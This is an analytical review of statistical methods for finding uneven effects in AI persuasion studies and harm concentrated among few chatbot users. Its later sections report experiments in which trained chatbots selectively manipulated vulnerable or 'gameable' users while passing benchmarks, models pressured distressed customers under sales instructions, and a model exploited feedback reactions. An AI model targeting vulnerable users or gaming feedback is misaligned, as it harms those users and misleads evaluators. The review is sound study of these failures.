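| Indirect, through neighbourhood poverty | 4% to 94% |
| Total | 34% to 48% |

The indirect bounds are too wide to be very useful. The split also needs assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee. The experiment randomised the voucher offers but not the neighbourhoods where families then lived, so the analysis assumes that the recorded characteristics account for everything that affected both neighbourhood poverty and mental health. A chatbot study that randomised conversations but not news reading would need the same kind of assumption.

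### Why equal variances do not prove equal effects

A common check for varying effects compares how widely outcomes spread in the two arms. If the treatment adds 5 points to everyone's rating, the average changes but the variance does not. It is tempting to conclude that equal variances show equal effects, but the algebra does not support this. Writing τ for the individual effect, Y(1) = Y(0) + τ, and therefore

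Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(τ) + 2 Cov(Y(0), τ).

The last term is twice the covariance between the individual effect and the baseline, which is the outcome the person would have without treatment. If people with low baselines gain more than people with high ones, the term is negative and can cancel the variance of the effects.

With the split system from the first section (+15 points for 60% of people, −10 for the rest), the individual effects have a variance of 150. If untreated ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, their variance is 625. If the effects are uncorrelated with untreated ratings, the treated variance would be 775, and a large study could detect the increase. If the correlation is about −.24, the treated variance would also be 625, and the check would not reveal that effects differ between people. Such a correlation is plausible on a scale from 0 to 100, where people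 with low ratings have more room to rise.

Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020) analysed 169 placebo-controlled trials covering 58,687 patients in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*. The standard deviations of outcomes in the drug and placebo arms were almost identical, with a ratio between 0.98 and 1.02. The average benefit was about 2 points on a standard depression scale. At a ratio of 1.02, the standard deviation of individual effects could be as high as 15.5 points if effects and placebo responses had a perfect negative correlation, but at most 1.5 points if they were uncorrelated.

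Volkmann and colleagues considered a nearly constant effect the simplest explanation and a strong negative correlation unlikely. But moderate negative correlations may be fairly common. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* reports significantly different outcome variances in 41 trials, about a fifth of its sample, and the treated arm had the smaller variance in 26 of them. According to the formula, a treatment can reduce the variance only if its effects vary and tend to be lower for people with higher baselines.

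Unequal variances can have other causes. In *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021) analysed a trial of online therapy for depression. After four months, scores had a standard deviation of 11.2 points with therapy and 13.5 without. The therapy seemed to work best for the most depressed patients, and accounting for initial severity removed more than half of the difference in variance. But scores cannot fall below zero, so crowding near the bottom of the scale may also have reduced the spread. Patients who do not follow the treatment can change the variance as well.

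Small trials often fail to detect that a treatment affects people differently. In *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*, Nestler and Salditt (2024) simulated a treatment whose effect rose with the baseline, which made the variance in the treated group about 1.56 times that in the control group. With normally distributed data, the best tests detected this about 20% of the time with 25 people per arm and 94% of the time with 250. With highly skewed outcomes, two tests that assume a normal distribution gave false positives more than half the time when the effect was the same for everyone. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* recommends treating variance comparisons as a screening tool, and they don't seem reliable enough for more than that.

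### Repeating the treatment

A crossover trial gives each participant both treatments, one after the other, in random order. *Submitted for Your Consideration* notes that a two-period crossover can't separate individual responses from other variation. A patient who does better on drug A than on drug B may simply have had a better month while taking A.

A repeated crossover gives each patient each treatment more than once, so researchers can see whether a patient's difference between treatments recurs. Suppose every patient takes both drugs in each of two rounds. The difference between the drugs in a round is the patient's individual effect plus chance variation. If the chance variation is unrelated between rounds, the covariance between the two differences equals the variance of the individual effects. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points in each round and correlate at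 .36, the individual effects have a variance of 36 (.36 × 10²) and a standard deviation of 6 points. Hierarchical models extend this calculation to less tidy data.

*The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* used this kind of design for blood pressure. Each patient took four standard drugs, one at a time, and then repeated two of them. Neither patients nor doctors knew which drug was in use. Without the repetition, if a patient seemed to respond better to one drug, the difference could have been due to the season or ordinary day-to-day variation.

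Such trials remain rare, and without them claims about how individuals respond have little support. In *Mastering variation* (2016), the statistician Stephen Senn concluded that the common belief that response to treatment has a strong personal element has no sound statistical basis. Senn was criticising the evidence, and his conclusion does not show that everyone responds alike.

Repetition works only if patients return to their starting point between treatments. Senn (2014) limits it to chronic diseases and assumes that the disease is stable. Blood pressure, for example, usually rises again after a patient stops taking a drug. An effect that instead lasts into the next period is called carry-over. *Response heterogeneity* raises this concern about psychological therapies. It also applies to persuasion studies, because a person having a second conversation on the same topic would already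 know the arguments and might already have changed their mind.

Researchers can instead use several topics per person. A participant might rate eight policies, talk to a persuasive chatbot about four chosen at random, and then rate all eight again. Comparing the rating changes on the discussed topics with those on the undiscussed topics shows how the person responded, and the four topics in each condition serve as repetitions.

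This substitution assumes that, apart from chance, the effect on a person for each topic equals the topic's average effect plus a personal amount that is the same for every topic. It also assumes that a conversation about one policy does not change opinions about the others, which is doubtful for related policies such as income tax and welfare spending.

The assumption that a chatbot affects each person by a constant amount is doubtful too. A loyal party supporter might move 10 points towards the chatbot's position when it argues for their party's policies and 10 points away when it argues against them. With equal numbers of both kinds of topic, these shifts average to zero, and the analysis would treat the person as unaffected by the chatbot. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* sets a related condition for medical trials, that researchers have no advance information that would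 help predict individual patients' responses. Political researchers often know which party a participant supports, so they can analyse topics that fit the person's party separately from topics that conflict with it. They would then need several topics of each kind, both with and without a persuasive conversation.

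## Experiments on AI persuasion: who moves, and in which direction

Persuasion experiments rarely repeat a conversation with the same person, so most of their evidence about differences between people comes from subgroup effects. On average, participants move towards the position the AI argues for. How far they move depends on what they thought beforehand, which model they talked to, and whether the researchers measured opinions or actions. Movement away from the AI's position is harder to find, and apparent cases may come from the rating scale or the choice of comparison group.

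### Average effects in the largest experiments

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on 707 political issues are the largest of these studies. The reported total of 76,977 participants is a count of responses from 42,357 people in Britain. Conversations with AI moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the stance the AI argued for. If half the sample disagreed at the start, the average among everyone else would be 3.6 points. That average would be negative only if more than about 62% of the sample disagreed at the start (9.4 / 15.2).

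The same experiments tested personalisation. Some models received the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalisation can work only if different people respond to different messages, and they take the small gain as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond.

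That inference covers only one kind of difference between people. Tailoring a message wouldn't persuade someone who moves away from the AI's position whatever it says, so the result doesn't limit how many such people there could be. The inference also depends on the models having made good use of what they knew about each person.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on the 2024 US presidential election (2,306 people) and the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530) and Poland (2,118). Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, talked to an AI that argued for a randomly chosen one, and then rated their preference again. The final ratings of people assigned to opposing AIs differed by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Telling the AI to avoid facts and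 evidence reduced the difference by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

These election experiments had no neutral conversation, so each difference combines the effects of two AIs and can hide a conversation that backfired. If the pro-Trump AI moved Trump's supporters 4 points towards him, and the pro-Harris AI also moved them 1 point towards him, the difference would still be 3 points in the expected direction. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the conversation gives a separate figure for each AI, but chance and the limits of the scale can distort these figures.

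Lin and colleagues also found that, in Canada and Poland, the effect varied with the policy under discussion. But participants had chosen the policy that mattered most to them, so this variation may come from differences between the people who chose each policy.

The researchers then used causal forests, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits participants by recorded characteristics to find groups with different treatment effects, then averages the results across many such splits. The Canadian forest used 19 characteristics. Trust in AI mattered most, and effects were larger among people who trusted it more. In Poland, age mattered most, and effects were smaller among older people. The researchers estimated these patterns on participants they had not used to build the forest, which guards against some false discoveries.

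A referee in the peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, objected that the manuscript discussed the forest plots as confirmatory evidence. The published supplement labels them exploratory. The characteristic that matters most differs between the two countries, so the plots are more useful for suggesting ideas to test in new samples than for explaining who is persuadable in general.

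In their manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues compared 10,101 participants living in Britain (3,590), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762), who took part in experiments on public policy, finance or health. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were more likely to commit to an action, even though their beliefs strengthened less often.

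The country tests pooled the experimental conditions and compared how often each outcome occurred. They did not compare how much the AI added to the effect of the information cards. Indian participants may therefore have been more willing to sign or donate regardless of what they had seen.

The negative result in the health experiment is also hard to interpret. One version of the AI strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did, but the cards also argued for one side. Akbulut and colleagues found the health cards unusually effective, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from a focus group. The AI may have been less persuasive than the cards without moving anyone away from the position it argued for.

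Cancellation is a greater concern when the average is close to zero. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found only a small average effect after eight weeks of AI persuasion. An average of 1 point, for example, could mean that everyone moved 1 point towards the AI's position, or that 55% moved 10 points towards it and 45% moved 10 points away.

If people's movements were unrelated to the views they would otherwise have held, the second pattern would raise a standard deviation of 25 points to about 27, which a study with thousands of participants could detect. However, an equal spread would not rule out opposite movements that cancel. A small effect on nearly everyone is still the simpler explanation, because experiments with larger average effects have found few groups that move away from the position being argued for.

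### Changing minds and collecting signatures

An average effect on one outcome may be a poor guide to the effect on another. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments in which models tried to persuade 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised average support for the petitions, but these two increases don't establish that people signed because the AI changed their minds.

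The detailed results don't fit that account well. The first experiment had 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second had eight persuasion strategies. Across these conditions, the effect on support was only weakly correlated with the effect on signing (.05 in the first experiment and .18 in the second). In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others.

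The correlations are imprecise because there are so few conditions. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −.47 to .55 for the first experiment and −.60 to .79 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The correlations are also ecological, meaning they are calculated across conditions rather than individuals, so even a correlation of zero would not show that the people who signed were different from the people whose opinions changed.

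Splitting participants by their initial support gives better evidence on that question. The effect on opinions was concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and the effect on signing among people who did. This analysis was exploratory, but a robustness check indicated that supporters' limited room to move up the opinion scale did not explain the pattern.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American election experiment. The AI changed candidate preferences mostly among people who opposed its candidate, and raised the stated likelihood of voting mostly among people who supported that candidate. The share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI, and the increase did not differ significantly between Harris and Trump supporters. Lin and colleagues suggest that the increases were similar because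 some Trump supporters changed candidate while some Harris supporters became more likely to vote.

An evaluation that measured only opinions would therefore miss much of the effect on people who already agreed with the AI. This matters for political campaigns, which often spend money to get existing supporters to act.

### A prompt that helps some models and hurts another

Pooling can also hide differences between AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to provide facts and evidence was the most effective of eight prompts, adding 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested the same information prompt on newer models, with 12,988 people in August 2025 and 6,157 in November. The conversations were about the minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should pay lower, in-state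 college tuition.

Averaged over models, the information prompt made little difference. In the second experiment, it raised the share of people on the AI's side by 14.0 percentage points on the minimum wage, compared with 13.7 for a plain instruction to persuade. On tuition the figures were 15.8 and 18.4. The results for individual models varied more:

| Model | Information prompt | Plain prompt | Difference |
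|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 19.2 | 18.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 18.2 | 16.4 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 15.6 | 14.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 12.7 | 17.1 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 20.3 | 17.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 13.6 | 15.9 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 13.7 | 10.4 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 11.0 | 20.4 | −9.4 |

The paper concludes that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence that it hurts GPT is much stronger than the evidence that it helps the other two. If the two estimates for each model are treated as independent, the differences in August have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The fall for GPT-4.1 is almost three times that size, while the gains for Claude and Grok are at most about half of it. The November estimates are less precise. The fall for GPT-5 is about twice its standard error,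 and the gains for Claude and Grok are smaller than theirs. Chance is unlikely to explain a large fall in two versions of GPT, but the prompt may not have helped Claude and Grok at all.

These differences between models become differences between people when people use different chatbots. An instruction that seems harmless or useless on average could make one company's chatbot more persuasive and another's less so, and an evaluator who tested only the pooled effect would have no reason to look for this.

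In the November experiment, the effect also depended on which side the AI took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 26.2 points when it argued for a policy and 11.8 when it argued against one. The AI always argued against the participant's initial view, so the first figure comes from the policies' opponents and the second from their supporters. The experiment can't show whether the arguments for the policies were stronger or the opponents were easier to persuade.

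### Voters who were already certain

The AI's effect appears to reverse sign in the Canadian election experiment, where an AI that encouraged people to vote seems to have discouraged its candidate's most committed supporters. Lin and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100%. After a conversation with the pro-Carney AI, the average rose by 5.4 points among Mark Carney supporters who had first answered below 100 and fell by 1.2 points among those who had answered 100.

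The other groups in Canada and Poland show a similar pattern:

| Supporters who talked to an AI on their own side | Less certain to vote | Most certain to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Carney (Canada) | +5.4 | −1.2 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | +5.6 | −0.9 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | +8.3 | −0.2 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | +2.4 | −0.6 |

Only the fall among Carney's supporters is statistically significant by the usual standard, with a p-value of .023. Lin and colleagues also calculated a q-value, which adjusts for the number of tests. It was .121, meaning that if they accepted every result at least this strong, they should expect about 12% to be false positives.

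The scale's upper limit could explain the whole fall. A person who answers 100 the first time can only repeat that answer or give a lower one, so any measurement noise lowers the group's average. If 6 of every 100 such people answered 80 the second time and the rest stayed at 100, the average would fall by 1.2 points even if the conversation had no effect on anyone.

The same process, regression to the mean, exaggerates the gains in the other group. An extreme measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so people who gave an unusually low first answer by chance would tend to give a higher second answer anyway. Lin and colleagues give regression to the mean as the likely reason for the falls among the most certain voters in Poland.

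Comparing randomly assigned groups can separate the effect of the conversation from that of the ceiling. Everyone who starts at 100 faces the same ceiling, whichever AI they talk to, so its effect should largely cancel out. In the American experiment, Trump supporters who started at 100 ended 0.8 points higher if they talked to the pro-Trump AI than if they talked to the pro-Harris one. The corresponding difference for Harris supporters was 0.5 points in favour of the pro-Harris AI. Both intervals exclude zero.

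This counts against the idea that an AI discourages committed voters by arguing for their own candidate. It doesn't rule it out, because the opposing AI had instructions to discourage the same voters from voting. Both AIs could have lowered turnout, with the opposing one lowering it more.

For Canada, the comparison between randomly assigned groups is less clear. Among all Carney supporters, the pro-Carney AI raised the stated likelihood of voting by 0.5 points relative to the pro-Poilievre AI, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.7. In a straight-line model, the estimated effect was 3.4 points lower for each additional standard deviation of initial likelihood. Under this model, the effect becomes negative just above the average initial likelihood, so the pro-Carney AI would have left the most certain supporters less likely to vote than the pro-Poilievre AI did. But the interval for the slope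 runs from −7.0 to 0.1, and the line depends heavily on people who were initially unlikely to vote.

The Canadian results therefore do not establish a reversal, but they cannot rule out a small one. To check, researchers would need to compare Carney supporters who started at exactly 100 across randomly assigned conversations, preferably including a neutral conversation.

Two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, proposed a related check for candidate preferences that would exclude anyone who already gave the AI's candidate the highest possible rating. Everyone still in the analysis could then move in either direction. The check wouldn't remove regression to the mean, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups would still be necessary.

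### The case for parallel persuasion

Many political researchers would expect the search for reversals to find very little. The political scientist Alexander Coppock set out this view in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). According to Hackenburg and colleagues' summary of the research behind it, new information reliably shifts people's attitudes in its direction, largely regardless of their starting beliefs, demographics or circumstances. Supporters and opponents of a policy may remain far apart, but both move the same way when they hear the same argument. Across 59 experiments, Coppock and two co-authors similarly found that political advertising had small effects whatever the message, sender or audience.

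The opposite prediction is backlash, in which an argument moves people away from the position it supports. Theories of politically motivated reasoning make this seem plausible. If people treat their opinions as part of a group identity, they might defend those opinions more strongly when challenged. Backlash should then be most common among people with strong views who hear the other side's case.

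An experiment by Lin and colleagues is a good test of this prediction. They recruited 501 people before a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, and this time they included a control group for people with strong views. The clearest test came from the 99 strong opponents. Those who heard the AI argue for legalisation ended, on average, 14.8 points more favourable to it than those in the control group. Among the 209 strong supporters, the AI's arguments against legalisation lowered support by an average of 5.6 points.

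The 193 people with less extreme views also moved toward the position they heard argued. Those who heard the case for legalisation ended 22.7 points higher than those who heard the case against it. The arguments moved people with more and less extreme views in the same direction, but by different amounts.

Other AI experiments had similar results. In the 707-issue study, people who initially disagreed moved further towards the AI's position than the average participant, the opposite of what backlash would cause. In the November experiment on the minimum wage and tuition, all four models moved both supporters and opponents of the policies towards the other side on average. The petition conversations also had broadly consistent effects across the eight petitions in each experiment.

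Research on tailored messages adds some indirect support. Argyle (2025) compared four types of AI persuasion and found little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals or letting people interact with the AI worked much better than a single generic message. If people differed greatly in which arguments moved them, tailoring should have helped more. Like the personalisation results of Hackenburg and colleagues, this finding provides little evidence about people who would resist every version of the message.

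*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which the AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken participants' existing views. Conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. A backlash against the AI's challenges would have made people more confident. Evaluators should not pool conversations with different aims, because the average would mix a real fall in confidence with no detectable change.

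Akbulut and colleagues found that participants were less likely to change their beliefs in the AI's favour when it appealed to guilt or fear. This is not clear evidence of backlash, because the appeals were not randomly assigned within conversations. The model may have used them in response to participants who were already resisting.

People can also resent an attempt to persuade them without changing their opinion on the issue. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that in both the United States and Britain, persuasive outreach made people feel that their freedom was more threatened. They also found such outreach less acceptable and expected its impact to be less positive. In Britain, it significantly reduced their willingness to take part. These effects would not appear in a study that measured only opinions on the issue, so irritation could be widespread even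 if backlash in opinions is rare.

For large groups defined by party or initial opinion, the evidence favours Coppock. An evaluator who knows only the average effect should expect most such groups to have moved in the same direction, though perhaps by very different amounts. Showing that a particular group moved the other way requires comparing people within that group who were randomly assigned to different conditions, not just measuring how the group changed from before to after.

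### What these tests leave open

A test for backlash checks whether a group's average effect is negative, so it can miss a minority within the group who moved away from the position being argued. The average of +5 hid the people who lost ground in the split system in the same way. Strong opponents of a position could, on average, move toward it about as much as everyone else, even if some of them moved further against it.

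Reports of results often blur this distinction. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that brief chats moved potential voters in three countries towards their less preferred candidate. That describes the average shift among voters on each side. The findings don't establish that any particular voter moved that way because of the conversation, or how many did.

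Figures for vote choice have the same limitation. In Canada, the share of participants who said they would vote for Carney rose by 5.0 points after a conversation with the pro-Carney AI. This is a net change, so the AI's side could have gained 5% of participants and lost none, or gained 12% and lost 7%. One referee asked Lin and colleagues for a separate analysis of people who crossed the midpoint between the candidates. Counting the crossings in each direction would separate gains from losses, but some people near the midpoint would cross it by chance, so the count would need a comparison group.

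Researchers can examine smaller groups, but the estimates soon become imprecise. In the Canadian experiment, the average effect on candidate preference had a standard error of about 1.3 points. For a subgroup containing a tenth of the participants, the standard error would be about three times as large, roughly 4 points, if its ratings were equally variable. An estimated effect of +5 in that subgroup would have a 95% interval from about −3 to +13, so researchers could not tell whether the group had moved as much as everyone else or slightly in the opposite direction.

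Subgroup tests are also limited to the characteristics researchers recorded. The forests in Lin and colleagues' study covered politics, demographics, religious belief and attitudes to AI, which is more than most studies collect. They could not isolate people who reacted badly for an unrecorded reason, such as a personal experience with the policy under discussion. Even if researchers recorded every relevant characteristic, the tests would still produce averages, and a randomised experiment usually can't show from those how many people moved backwards.

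People who agree to take part may not be typical either. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Someone who strongly dislikes that prospect can decline, and the results will not include them. Outside an experiment, the same person might meet a persuasive chatbot without warning.

Others leave partway through. In the experiments on 707 issues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after random assignment and gave no final rating, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming these people had not changed their opinions, and the main results held. This is a reasonable check on the average, but it could easily miss people who moved away from the AI's position. If 3% of people left because the conversation had moved them 20 points away from that position,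 counting them correctly would lower the average by only 0.6 points.

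## Harm concentrated in a small group of users

An AI system can treat almost everyone well and still seriously harm a small group. The average over all users may barely change, and a random sample of conversations may include too few of the affected people for anyone to notice. Researchers have deliberately produced this pattern in training experiments, but it is harder to establish whether it also occurs in deployed chatbots.

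### A chatbot that singled out 2% of users

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and some want to use ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens if some of those users reward harmful advice. They used the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to simulate the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The chatbot they trained started as a copy of the same model.

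In each round, the chatbot replied to a new batch of messages. The researchers then trained it to imitate the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid replying as it had in the bottom sixteenth.

In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling, smoking or anger. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit, while other users rewarded sound advice. Before replying, the chatbot saw a short profile of the user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that other users were independent.

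Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in a trait unrelated to vulnerability, whether the person liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to behave harmfully towards those who liked red. In another version, both kinds of user started with identical profiles and messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

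Williams and colleagues then ran standard benchmarks. Two measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, by checking whether the model changed its answers to quiz questions or its feedback on a piece of work to suit the user's stated opinion. A third measured how often the model completed sentences offensively. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. The benchmark questions didn't include profiles of gullible users, so probably nothing in them triggered the harmful behaviour, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't have revealed it.

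Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. A language model could detect the harm when given the chatbot's replies to the kinds of users in the chatbot's training data, but only someone with access to those conversations can run this check.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues assumed that some people would reward harmful encouragement, and they considered a test on real people too costly and ethically difficult. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority would do so. The experiment can't show how large that minority is, or how often ordinary training produces a chatbot that gives harmful encouragement.

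### Replications and other routes to targeting

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the gap in harmfulness between replies to gameable users and replies to other users. In the therapy setting, larger models developed smaller gaps, with a rank correlation of −.84 between size and gap. In the settings for general advice and political questions, larger models developed larger gaps (.81 and .72). In further tests, they traced the reversal to features such as whether the chatbot played a therapist and whether it had to infer the user's type from their writing.

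Training on flawed feedback therefore does not always produce selective harm. In the therapy setting, many of the larger models received high ratings with fairly safe replies. Most safety benchmarks again failed to predict which models would become harmful.

These results are weaker evidence about very small groups, because half of the users were gameable. The training method also differed, since Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same message, while Williams and colleagues kept the ten best-rated conversations out of 160. Keeping only the best-rated conversations can give a small group a large influence on training. If 2% of users are gameable, about three of the 160 conversations would be with them, and all three could be among the ten kept.

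Training on real feedback has produced milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to attract "love" reactions from users. In its most aggressive version, the share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users had often given affectionate farewells a "love" reaction. This shows that the model exploited the feedback, but not whether it would have targeted vulnerable people.

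A chatbot can also single out vulnerable people because a business tells it to sell something. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then instructed the model to promote the other one. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed in one sentence, which might say that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. The researchers measured how much more the models used that sentence to pressure the customer after the instruction, and compared the increases within each pair.

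Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers who were distressed or short of money more than they exploited matched controls. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their controls, and by 6.7 points more for distressed customers. For customers who knew little about the subject, the increase was 3.4 points smaller than for their controls, and for those with nobody to consult there was no difference. The average of these four differences is only about 3.4 points. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the assigned option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so models can resist such instructions. The study measured what the models wrote, and no real customers took part.

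### How a high rate becomes a low one

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users, and never to anyone else. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the overall rate of harm is 0.90 × 0.02, or 1.8%. The chatbot would pass a test that requires 98% of conversations to be safe.

The same dilution affects average scores. If vulnerable users lose 20 points on a 100-point wellbeing scale and nobody else changes, the average falls by 0.4 points.

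With a standard deviation of 25 points, a randomised trial would need about 61,000 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.4-point fall at the usual 5% significance level. A trial that recruited only vulnerable users would need about 25 per arm. In general, if only a share q of participants is affected, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/q², or 2,500 when q is 2%.

Finding no harm in a sample limits how high the harm rate is likely to be, but does not show that it is zero. If a fraction p of conversations are harmful, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the rate.

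| Random conversations, none harmful | Highest plausible overall rate | Highest plausible rate in a vulnerable 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | No useful limit |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% |

The last column assumes that the vulnerable group has 2% of the conversations and suffers all the harm. A random sample of 100 conversations with the chatbot in the example would have a 16% chance of containing no harmful cases.

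These limits also assume that reviewers recognise every harmful case and that the sample represents real use. A thousand conversations from 50 people would be much less informative than a thousand from a thousand different people.

Evaluations can avoid diluting harm to a small group by testing situations that involve vulnerable users. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported "delusional spirals", in which long exchanges with a chatbot amplified false beliefs. It gives current chatbots 677 conversation histories from these transcripts and checks how the chatbots continue them. The chatbots still showed behaviours associated with the spirals.

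Conversation length also matters. In tests on suicide and self-harm in late 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations, which varied in severity. Because both figures describe performance in difficult situations, an evaluator also needs to know how often those situations arise to estimate how many people are affected.

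### What usage data reveal

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of situation. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so very small percentages represent many people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, out of 800 million |
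|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The sample size an evaluator needs depends on whether they sample users or messages. By the rule of three, they would need about 4,300 users or 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including at least one sign of psychosis or mania. In the suicide row, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The same person can appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

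These figures don't measure the rate of harm, because a person in distress may receive a good reply. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. It did not publish the rates of unsatisfactory replies in ordinary use before and after the update, so readers can't work out how many of the 560,000 people received one.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also looked at the chatbot's side of the conversation. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, which includes confirming a delusion. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in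 1,300.

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations. If its share grew, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships were no safer.

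Most of these figures measure the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted or acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since users may never return to tell the chatbot what happened. To protect privacy, they analyzed each conversation separately, so the results don't show whether a few people account for most of the cases.

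Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs up more often than average. This makes the assumption behind the 2024 training experiment more plausible, although some of those users may have been right to value the advice.

Users sounding happier is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. Anthropic found that people's sentiment typically becomes more positive during conversations about personal problems, and took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. But someone may also sound happier because the chatbot has just confirmed their grandiose belief.

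In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. They used classifiers to measure how often each person's conversations contained emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most people rarely or never showed most of these cues. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, some users showed more cues and others fewer, and these changes would partly cancel out in an average.

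### Errors and missing comparisons

When a condition is rare, even an accurate classifier may flag more healthy people than unwell ones. Suppose 700 out of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. The estimated rate would be 0.16%, when the true rate was 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

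A classifier can do well in validation and still misestimate the rate of severe cases. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's rating. By that standard, a moderate case rated as severe counts as agreement. Because severe cases are so rare, mistaking even a small share of moderate cases for severe ones could considerably raise the measured rate of severe cases.

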